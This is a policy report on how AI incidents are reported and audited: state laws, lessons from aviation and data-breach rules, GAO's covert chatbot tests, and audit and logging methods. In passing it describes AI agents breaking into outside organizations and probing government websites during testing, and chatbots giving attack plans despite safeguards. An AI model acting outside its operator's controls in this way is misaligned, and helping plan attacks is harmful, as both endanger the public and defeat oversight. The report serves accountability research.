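The penalties for not reporting differ between California and New York. California's SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face this penalty, although smaller frontier developers must also report. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

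Both states had considered much larger penalties. California lawmakers reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a state Assembly analysis. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed allowed up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's SB 315. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that Illinois and New York expressly prevent private parties from suing under their laws. California also leaves civil penalties to its attorney general but does not expressly prevent private suits.

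Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.005% of that company's sales.

Even a large fine has no effect on events the law doesn't cover. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI could therefore have told California nothing about it without risking the $1 million fine.

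Kolt and colleagues also proposed a kind of bond for voluntary reporting systems. Developers would pay in advance and get the money back gradually as they participated in good faith. The organizers could then penalize a company for not reporting without having to win a lawsuit. But they would first have to persuade companies to pay, and someone would still have to notice when a company failed to report.

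A government could also require victims to report incidents. Hiding an incident would then be riskier for a developer, because the government might hear about it from a victim. But victims often don't know what happened. Services Australia learned of its own breach from OpenAI, and a volunteer who runs a small website may notice only odd traffic. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular AI agents. Without them, the requirement would burden victims with paperwork and produce many reports that don't identify a developer.

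### Findings from nine industries

Wei and Heim examined US incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They use seven design choices to describe a reporting system. The last column of the table describes California's SB 53 in the same terms.

| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Warning the authorities, backed by fines |
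| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers and the public report to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and some security |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for developers |
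| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review, optional sharing and an anonymized annual summary |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. A system for learning needs candid reports, and the threat of punishment discourages candor. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare in practice and suggest that governments may need separate ones. The AI Office has both roles. After OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, it responded with formal requests for more. The requests may have been justified, but other companies might volunteer less next time.

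Most safety incidents are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Systems for reporting near misses tend to be voluntary, and researchers agree that organizations should not punish people who report their own near misses.

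Mandatory reporting systems usually cover severe harm. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main database, come from device manufacturers that are legally required to report. The estimate doesn't show what share of malfunctions manufacturers report.

Mandates also need clear thresholds. When American car safety regulators made vague requests for documents about defects, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or gave confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulators had identified. An AI developer could similarly exploit California's vague threshold of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

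Voluntary reporting channels can fill some of the gaps, because severe events are rare and many people may know about smaller ones. Companies and employees tend to trust these channels more when the agency running them cannot punish anyone.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's near-miss reporting system for American aviation, dates from 1975. A pilot must file a report within ten days to avoid a fine or a suspended license for an unintentional violation. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

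The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of roughly 40,000 a year. Nobody knows what share of near misses these represent, because pilots choose what to report. The reporting rate is better known for collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, which airlines and pilots also generally report voluntarily. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of these collisions, using a main source and at least ten others. This high rate is encouraging, but it may partly reflect that bird strikes often leave dents a mechanic can see and are seldom the pilot's fault.

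The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, and NASA runs both. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads (3%) had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted operator were not enough to persuade most railroads to take part.

AI developers may behave more like the railroads. Pilots report to protect their licenses, but developers worry about lawsuits and competitors, which a regulator's waiver does not address. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share technical details that others would need in order to learn from an incident. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs also depend on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A general-purpose model can cause harm in any industry, so no single regulator has the close relationship with everyone involved that the FAA has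 with airlines.

### Data-breach laws

California's data-breach law took effect in 2003, and every American state has had one since 2018. These laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen certain kinds of personal data. Many also require a report to the state attorney general. In Europe, companies usually have 72 hours to report a breach to a regulator. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 such reports a day in the year to January 2025.

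Under-reporting is hard to measure because hidden breaches don't appear in the statistics. The FBI had an unusual chance to measure it after secretly gaining access to the computers of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' files and demanded ransoms. Investigators could see whom Hive had attacked and found that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. Many may not have been legally required to report, so the figure mainly shows how poorly voluntary reporting can work when publicity is embarrassing.

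Mandatory reporting seems to help. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, which found that when companies had to report breaches to a state's attorney general, consumers made on average 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report. Kesari also examined a loophole that let companies leave breaches of encrypted data unreported even when thieves had also taken the key needed to read it. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

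A company that hides a data breach can face large fines if it is discovered. Uber concealed a 2016 theft of data about 57 million people, and in 2018 it paid American states $148 million to settle the matter. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

A data breach is easier to regulate than most AI incidents because the company usually has a list of the people affected and a fairly clear event to report. Stolen data also tends to turn up for sale. A jailbreak may have no identifiable victim, and the only record may be on the developer's computers. If reporting costs $50 million and the chance of exposure is only 5%, then under the earlier formula, reporting is worthwhile only if the fine exceeds $900 million. If reporting cost $10 million, a fine above $100 million would be enough. For incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover, lowering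 the cost of reporting may work better than raising the fine.

### Voluntary or binding?

The White House presents the Accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. Basu quotes Trump as praising "tremendous self-policing", and David Sacks credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing, "Safety is how trust is earned." The need to earn trust is a commercial reason for companies to behave well without a law.

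Federal agencies have since added a voluntary reporting channel. In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise an operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Developers can also share near misses. The guidance excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, so it would not cover most jailbreaks.

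This channel covers many events that the state laws leave out, but companies might not use it. A similar confidential system for pilots received two million reports, while one for railroads attracted 3% of companies. The Accord neither asks companies to report to the government nor protects those that do. Its supporters can fairly say that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several breakouts without a clear legal duty to do so. But outside researchers exposed the RubyGems case, and Mills reported that many of the episodes under review were not yet public. The total number of incidents is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share companies report.

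Several companies want common rules, preferably national or international ones. OpenAI's federal blueprint would replace state laws, and AI executives proposed a shared standards framework to G7 leaders in June 2026. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

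Experience with reporting cyberattacks supports the companies' case for a single system. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. One form would take less work to complete and make patterns easier to see. But a federal law that removed state reporting requirements without an equivalent replacement would probably lead to fewer reports. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, but he still suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime.

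Critics of the Accord want enforceable duties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The Accord also names no public body to enforce it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly calls for the companies' G7 proposal to be made enforceable and for governments and civil society to help write the standards.

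State lawmakers had already made this argument. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Legislature's finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, before signing SB 315, said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability".

Kesari's results support the critics, since companies seem to behave differently when they must report. The encryption loophole suggests that they will also use any gaps in a definition. By that standard, the state laws are weak because they exclude most of the incidents companies had in 2026.

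Jeanmarie would make reporting mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and leave it voluntary for near misses. Most of the nine industries do something similar. GovAI would also require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. GovAI's approach is probably better for breakouts and stolen weights, because only a few companies know about them and the railroads' example suggests that those companies might not report them voluntarily. For ordinary jailbreaks, which are far more numerous, a protected voluntary channel would be easier to run.

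## Checking without access to the company

Someone has to check that companies report incidents, whether reporting is voluntary or required. An outsider who cannot see a developer's records can still read what the company publishes, look for traces its models have left elsewhere, and test its products while posing as an ordinary customer.

### Scoring companies from their documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, carried out the first comprehensive check on the 2023 White House commitments. They scored 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company earned a point if the researchers found one of its own public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. They excluded leaks, news reports, outside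 analysis and anything published after December 31, 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points. A company with weak security around its weights may also fail to notice when someone steals them, and so fail to report the theft.

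Some of those zeros are less worrying than they look. Several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Others may have good security but avoid describing it because that would help thieves.

Wang and colleagues mainly criticized the design of the commitments. The companies made public promises to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept them or to inform the public. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done, so a company could have fully kept the other seven and scored zero on all of them. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a progress report after, for example, six months.

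None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company monitors its customers for misuse, because the commitments did not include this. A company could therefore get a perfect score without doing any such monitoring. Four of the indicators concern sharing information, including with governments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) addresses the subject more directly, since one of its indicators is "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications". The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

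| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | no |
| xAI | F | D | no |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | no |
| Mistral | F | D- | no |

Incident reporting is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. The others include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, what it says about regulation, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts graded whole domains, so no company has a grade for incident reporting alone. Anthropic's B+ and Mistral's D- therefore don't establish how well either company notifies governments.

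The index's recommendations are more specific. The institute advised OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which suggests it considered OpenAI's existing promises insufficient. It credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", although Z.ai had no published safety framework.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose 12 of 20 companies have a program to catch insider threats, but only five describe it publicly. Someone scoring them from public documents would give five companies a point and 15 a zero, even though seven of those 15 have a program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero means only that their search found no sufficient evidence.

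A company can earn a point for publishing an incident-reporting procedure even if the staff on duty during an incident have never read it. Companies can also raise their scores by publishing more without changing what they do. The AI Safety Index concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice, because leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring messages that differed from how their companies behaved.

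The index also could not account for incidents that companies had not yet discovered. Anthropic's models had broken into at least one outside organization during tests by June 3, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, but Anthropic did not discover this until late July. The experts, who could not have known about the break-in, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies. Someone relying on public documents cannot tell whether a company has had no incidents or has failed to notice them.

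Document checks are better at catching changes in the promises themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anyone who keeps the old version of a policy can compare it with the new one, and the company can hardly dispute the change.

### Traces on the open web

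Some incidents leave evidence that outsiders can find. Transluce, the evaluation lab that reported an attempted hack of the Education Department's civil rights office, came across data on the open web about what OpenAI's agents had been doing on government websites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the lab took this data to OpenAI. The lab also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at government websites in five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. The Education Department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

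If outsiders find an incident that a company has not disclosed, the company may have missed it, may still be investigating, or may have decided to say nothing. Outsiders can't tell which from one case, but they can roughly estimate the share of incidents the company discloses by checking how many of the incidents they find were already disclosed. Suppose they find 20 incidents involving a company's agents, and the company had already disclosed 12 of them. This suggests that the company discloses about 60% of its incidents. If it has disclosed 30 in total, the true number would be about 50. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many of them turn up in a later catch.

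The estimate is reliable only if companies are no more likely to disclose the incidents outsiders can find than other incidents. They probably are more likely to, because a company has a stronger reason to disclose something that others may discover, and in that case the 60% is too high. The method is also nearly useless for misuse by customers, since a private conversation with a chatbot leaves nothing on the open web.

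### Four undercover tests

Outsiders can test how a company handles misuse by posing as misusers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of the four most widely used chatbots in the United States: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO dated the report October 16 and released it on November 18.

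The investigators chose two scenarios with the help of experts: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labeled the results A to D, without revealing which letter stood for which company. They tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

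All four provided information that GAO judged enough to plan and carry out an attack, including methods and specific locations. Three also suggested when to attack. Each test took less than 12 hours. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Hassan, who will chair the Senate's Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to hold hearings on AI risks.

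GAO checked the plans through research, interviews with experts and visits to some of the suggested sites, but it did not build or attack anything. It found some mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and another ignored high walls that would have hidden the targets. According to GAO, the chatbots assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. This weakens the argument that a model adds little when the facts are already public. However, GAO did not have a comparison group try to plan the same attacks with a search engine, so the tests don't measure how much time an attacker would save.

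The companies did not reject the findings outright. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but said it could not verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok and is called xAI in the index, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. This is plausible, but only a new test could show how much difference the improvements made.

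*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a company founder's essay on the tests, reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. If each response independently had that chance of falling short, a user who received 325 of them would have a 95% chance of getting at least one that did. OpenAI also judged the responses separately, while GAO judged what a person could do with all of them together. Both could be right if much of the useful information came in answers that looked acceptable individually.

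### Did anyone notice the testers?

GAO got past the safeguards of every chatbot, but in each case the safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information. The automatic checks had therefore detected a problem, and a developer could have used those signals to look more closely at the account.

The companies' visible responses came after a real attacker would already have had the information. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, but GAO could not tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors, so at most three companies visibly responded after testing.

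It is unclear whether any company told the police about the testers. The conversations gave strong grounds for considering it. In both bombing tests, the chatbot suggested a method, a specific building, and an exact date and time. OpenAI's reviewers had once looked for these kinds of details before treating a threat as imminent. A company might have sent the case to human reviewers who recognized an undercover test or decided the user was not serious. GAO could not have seen either outcome from its side of the chat.

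GAO's tests did not check whether companies notify governments of incidents. California's law doesn't require companies to report a jailbreak that harms nobody, so a company that detected all of GAO's testing could lawfully have left it unreported.

GAO reasonably chose not to name the company behind each result, because a ranking based on one test per company, in two different scenarios, would have been unfair. But without the names, customers cannot tell which company suspended the account, and the other three face little public pressure to do the same.

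### Testers the company has invited

Government institutes and paid security researchers also test models from outside, usually with the developer's permission. Their results against GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's classifiers suggest that safeguards are getting harder to break but that skilled testers still succeed.

Companies often pay for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a flaw. The number of flaws reported depends heavily on the reward and on who takes part. An unclaimed prize may mean that the safeguard is strong, or that the best attackers found better-paid work. The rules can also limit what the public learns. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, it required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

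Invited testers are good at finding weaknesses in a filter, because they have time and sometimes technical details that a criminal would lack. Their tests reveal much less about how the company handles suspicious accounts, because it has no reason to ban people it invited to attack its model and won't report them to the police. Testers can only find out how the company treats an unknown customer by signing up as one.

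### Turning covert tests into a measurement

A single successful test proves that a failure is possible but gives very little information about how often it happens. If only 5% of such attempts worked on a chatbot, one test would still succeed one time in 20. GAO's result for any one company therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. If all four companies had the same success rate, four successes out of four would put it above about 47% with the same confidence, but there is no good reason to assume they do.

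Measuring a miss rate takes many attempts. Let m be the share of attempts that a company misses. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

If a company catches all n attempts, the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give it a 5% chance of catching them all. For a reasonably large n, this rate is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a company that catches all of 60 attempts probably has a true miss rate below 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

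The rule applies only when the company misses nothing. The table gives exact upper limits for several results, including some with misses.

| Attempts | Missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Three misses in 60 attempts is a miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could easily be twice that. No one could tell from this result whether a company had kept a promise to catch at least 95% of attempts.

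These limits hold only for the kinds of attempt the testers made. Suppose a monitor catches every attempt in English but misses half of those in other languages, which a fifth of real attackers use. It would catch all 60 attempts in an English-only test but still miss 10% of real attackers. To get the same 5% limit separately for five kinds of misuse, testers would need 300 attempts. According to Brinsa, the test material that GAO's investigators took from published sources failed on all four chatbots, so every company would have had a perfect record if GAO had used only that material.

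The attempts also have to be independent. Sixty slight rewordings of one request are closer to one attempt than to sixty, because a filter that detects one will probably detect the rest. Testers can reduce this problem by having several people design attempts separately and then drawing at random from the full set. They should also fix the number of attempts in advance, so that they can't stop as soon as the results suit them.

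Before starting, the testers need to decide whether a refusal, a suspended account or a police referral counts as a catch, because the choice could greatly change the results. In GAO's tests, all four companies would pass if a single refusal counted. One or two at most might pass if the company had to restrict the account within a day, and none would pass if it had to restrict the account before giving useful information. For a promise to monitor misuse, action against the account is probably the best measure, because a determined user can try again after a refusal.

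A monitor could also pass by suspending nearly everyone, so testers should mix in harmless conversations on similar subjects, such as a nurse asking about poisons or an engineer asking how substations fail. A company that suspends all 60 simulated attackers but also 30 of 60 harmless users has a poor monitor.

A government could afford this. GAO planned to end a test after 24 working hours if a chatbot had provided nothing useful. At that limit, 60 attempts would take 1,440 hours per company, or 5,760 hours for four companies. That is a year's work for between three and four people, plus the experts who judge the answers. The tests would also need repeating, because companies change their models, as they did in the seven months between GAO's tests in April and the release of its report. Smaller tests every few months would probably be more useful than one large test every two years.

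Even a well-designed covert test covers only what a customer can see. A company may leave a suspicious account open while its staff investigate, so that the user does not destroy evidence or move elsewhere. A tester cannot tell this company from one that has noticed nothing. Testers can give the company a list of their accounts afterwards and ask what it recorded about each, but they would have to trust its answer unless someone could inspect the records.

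### Protecting testers

Most developers' terms of use forbid bypassing safeguards, so a company can ban a covert tester and might threaten to sue. The risk of prosecution in the United States has fallen. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against computer hacking, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to use that law against good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes getting a chatbot to give dangerous answers.

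*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. Such a promise would help, but a company that exempts researchers from bans in advance has to know who they are, so their tests can't be covert. It would be better for companies to monitor and ban these researchers like any other users, then restore their accounts once they show that they were testing.

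A tester also takes a personal risk, because a company that monitors well may call the police about the conversation, and officers who expect to find a bomber may arrive armed. Testers could reduce this risk by depositing a sealed description of the test with a lawyer or a government agency beforehand, along with a phone number that police can call at any hour. GAO can probably arrange this more easily than a graduate student, which is a good reason for a public agency to run the most alarming tests.

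Some tests may be illegal even when done for research. In the United States, a researcher who gets a model to produce sexual images of children could be committing a crime. Covert tests by private researchers therefore cannot safely cover one of the most common reasons that companies report users.

### When companies recognize a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI developer that could recognize testers could similarly apply stricter filters to the testers' accounts or assign its best reviewers to them.

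A developer might recognize covert testers by a government network, a shared payment card, or a group of new accounts that all ask about weapons. Identity checks make testers easier to spot. GAO used covert accounts in the spring, and since July Anthropic has been able to request photo ID and a selfie from users it suspects of abuse. A tester using an invented name would fail that check, and the developer could look up anyone using a real name. For future tests, agencies may need official cover identities or ordinary volunteers with older accounts.

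A filter can recognize a test without any dishonesty by the company, because developers train their filters on published examples of attacks. A test that reuses those examples will make a filter look better than it is. New test cases avoid this problem, but they become less useful each time a company sees them. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, which helps them fix weaknesses but means the next test will need different material.

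Testers can check for special treatment by running the same mix of attempts openly and covertly. Suppose a company catches 57 of 60 attempts from accounts it knows belong to testers, but 36 of 60 from accounts it doesn't know are theirs. That difference is far too large to be chance. The company may be cheating, or its staff may pay more attention when they know they are being watched. In either case, the covert rate of 60% is the better estimate of how often it catches real attackers' attempts.

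## Checking from inside the company

An auditor with access to a company's records can look up what a covert tester has to guess, such as whether staff investigated a suspicious account. The Accord's reported terms do not explain how its external auditors should work, but much of the procedure already exists in financial and security auditing.

### An audit in six steps

The table sets out an audit of both promises, to monitor misuse and to notify governments of serious incidents.

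| Step | Access the auditor needs | How to protect users |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the claim to test | Policies, internal definitions, a list of every product and interface | No user data needed |
| Trace sampled alerts from flag to decision | Alert logs, case files, records of bans and police referrals | Replace names with codes, and show text only if the decision depends on it |
| Sample closed cases for events the company should have reported | Incident files, agents' transcripts, copies of notifications | Let auditors read files on the company's computers but not copy them |
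| Test whether controls worked over a whole period | Daily counts, records of outages and changed settings | Use totals only |
| Interview staff | Private conversations with people the auditor chooses | Discuss cases without naming users |
| Publish | A contractual right to publish | Report totals, and merge very small groups |

A company's claims have to be specific enough that an auditor could find them false. "We monitor for misuse" is too vague, because it would be true of a company that scanned one conversation in a million. An auditor could test a claim that a classifier scored every conversation on every product between January and June, and that a person decided on each urgent alert within 24 hours. A claim about notification has to state which events the company reports, to whom and how quickly.

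Few companies make claims like these. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls their claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophes, thinks outside investigators should concentrate for now on producing evidence. Promises about misuse monitoring should be easier to verify, because they can consist of counts and deadlines. But the California Legislature made it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework, so the state could fine a company for missing any exact target it set there.

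The auditor should trace a random sample of alerts from the classifier's raw output, because a list of the cases that staff opened would leave out every alert that nobody looked at. For each alert, the auditor checks when it arrived, who reviewed it, what they decided and why, and whether any banned account stopped working. If the auditor finds no failures in 300 sampled alerts, the failure rate is probably below 1%. The most serious alerts are rare, so the auditor should examine all of them rather than a sample. An auditor who had read the file on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in 2025 could have asked why the company considered a ban sufficient.

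For many alerts, the auditor can check the timing and the action taken without reading the conversation. When the auditor needs to read the text, the company can remove identifying details first. Its staff might also remove the detail that made a case serious, so the auditor should be able to see the originals of a few randomly chosen files. For customers with zero data retention, there may be no text, in which case the auditor can check only what the alert recorded.

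When reviewing closed cases, the auditor applies the reporting rule before seeing what the company concluded. Suppose a company has 2,000 closed incident files, and an auditor samples 200 and finds four events that the company should have reported but didn't. That suggests about 40 unreported events across all the files, though the true number could plausibly be from 11 to 100.

The sample also has to include material the company never treated as an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's review of 141,000 test runs relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for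 Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as severe as the four.

An auditor could check a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the initial scan cleared. But finding no incidents in a sample of 3,000 would show only that the rate of missed incidents was probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 472,000 transcripts with missed incidents. The auditor should therefore also plant artificial break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

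### Testing a whole period

A monitor that works on the day an auditor visits may have been off for most of the year. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about a report by the company, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. The gap led the company to revise its rating of some chemical and biological risks.

Security auditors distinguish between checking the design of a control on one date and checking how it worked over several months. For misuse monitoring, an auditor can compare the number of conversations the company served each day with the number the classifier scored. If the company served 10 million on a Tuesday and scored 9.2 million, it left 800,000 unmonitored. The auditor can do this without reading any user's text, and a company that ran the comparison daily could notice a gap within a day. The comparison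 would not show whether the classifier scored conversations accurately, so the auditor also needs records of its test results and threshold changes.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered February 16 to March 16. A fixed period makes the results easier to interpret, but a company that knows the dates in advance can be unusually careful during that time. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the dates afterwards, as long as the company has kept its logs.

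### Interviews and publication

Interviews can uncover things nobody wrote down. An auditor might ask reviewers whether a manager has ever overruled them when they wanted to report something, or ask the night shift whom they would call about a breakout. The auditor should choose whom to interview, and managers should not be in the room. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

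The published report should give the exact claim, the sample sizes and the errors found, and describe anything the company removed. Cotra argues that publishing the underlying evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. Some details have to stay secret, such as the wording that gets past a filter.

### Logs that reveal changes

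An audit depends on records that the company itself keeps and could alter. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two different texts that give the same string. If someone edits entry 50 in a log of 100, the fingerprints of that entry and the 50 after it no longer match.

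A company that controls the whole log could edit entry 50 and recalculate every later fingerprint. To prevent this, it has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the auditor, at regular intervals. If it does this daily, it can secretly rewrite at most one day of entries. The outsider learns almost nothing about users from a fingerprint, provided the company adds a random value to each entry so that nobody can guess short entries. If the company stores conversations separately and logs only their fingerprints, it can delete a conversation when its retention period ends without breaking the chain.

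The chain cannot prove that anyone logged an event. Every fingerprint will still match if the classifier was off, or if staff discussed a breakout by telephone and never opened a case. The fingerprints will also match if someone logged a false statement, such as "reviewed, no concern", about a conversation nobody had read.

Auditors can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records kept for another purpose, such as billing records, since the company charges for a conversation whether or not a classifier scored it. An auditor can also have a suspicious conversation from an ordinary account, then check whether it appears in the log. Neither method would reliably uncover an incident that staff deliberately kept out of every system.

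### Estimating incidents nobody reported

An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists, as outsiders can with the incidents they find on the open web. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents, independent sources find 20, and eight are on both lists. The estimated total is:

40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100

The company therefore missed about 60 incidents. Independent sources found 12 of them, and the other 48 are on neither list. The estimated total number of incidents is rough because it is based on only eight matches, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 55 to 135. It also depends on the auditor recognizing when two descriptions refer to the same event. If the auditor overlooked two of the eight matches, the estimated total would rise to 133.

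The estimate is too low when publicized incidents tend to appear on both lists, because the overlap is then larger than it would be by chance. The table shows how large the error is for 200 hypothetical incidents, 50 of which were publicized.

| | Publicized | Obscure | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Reported by the company | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Found independently | 30 | 15 | 45 |
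| On both lists | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 150 | 117 |

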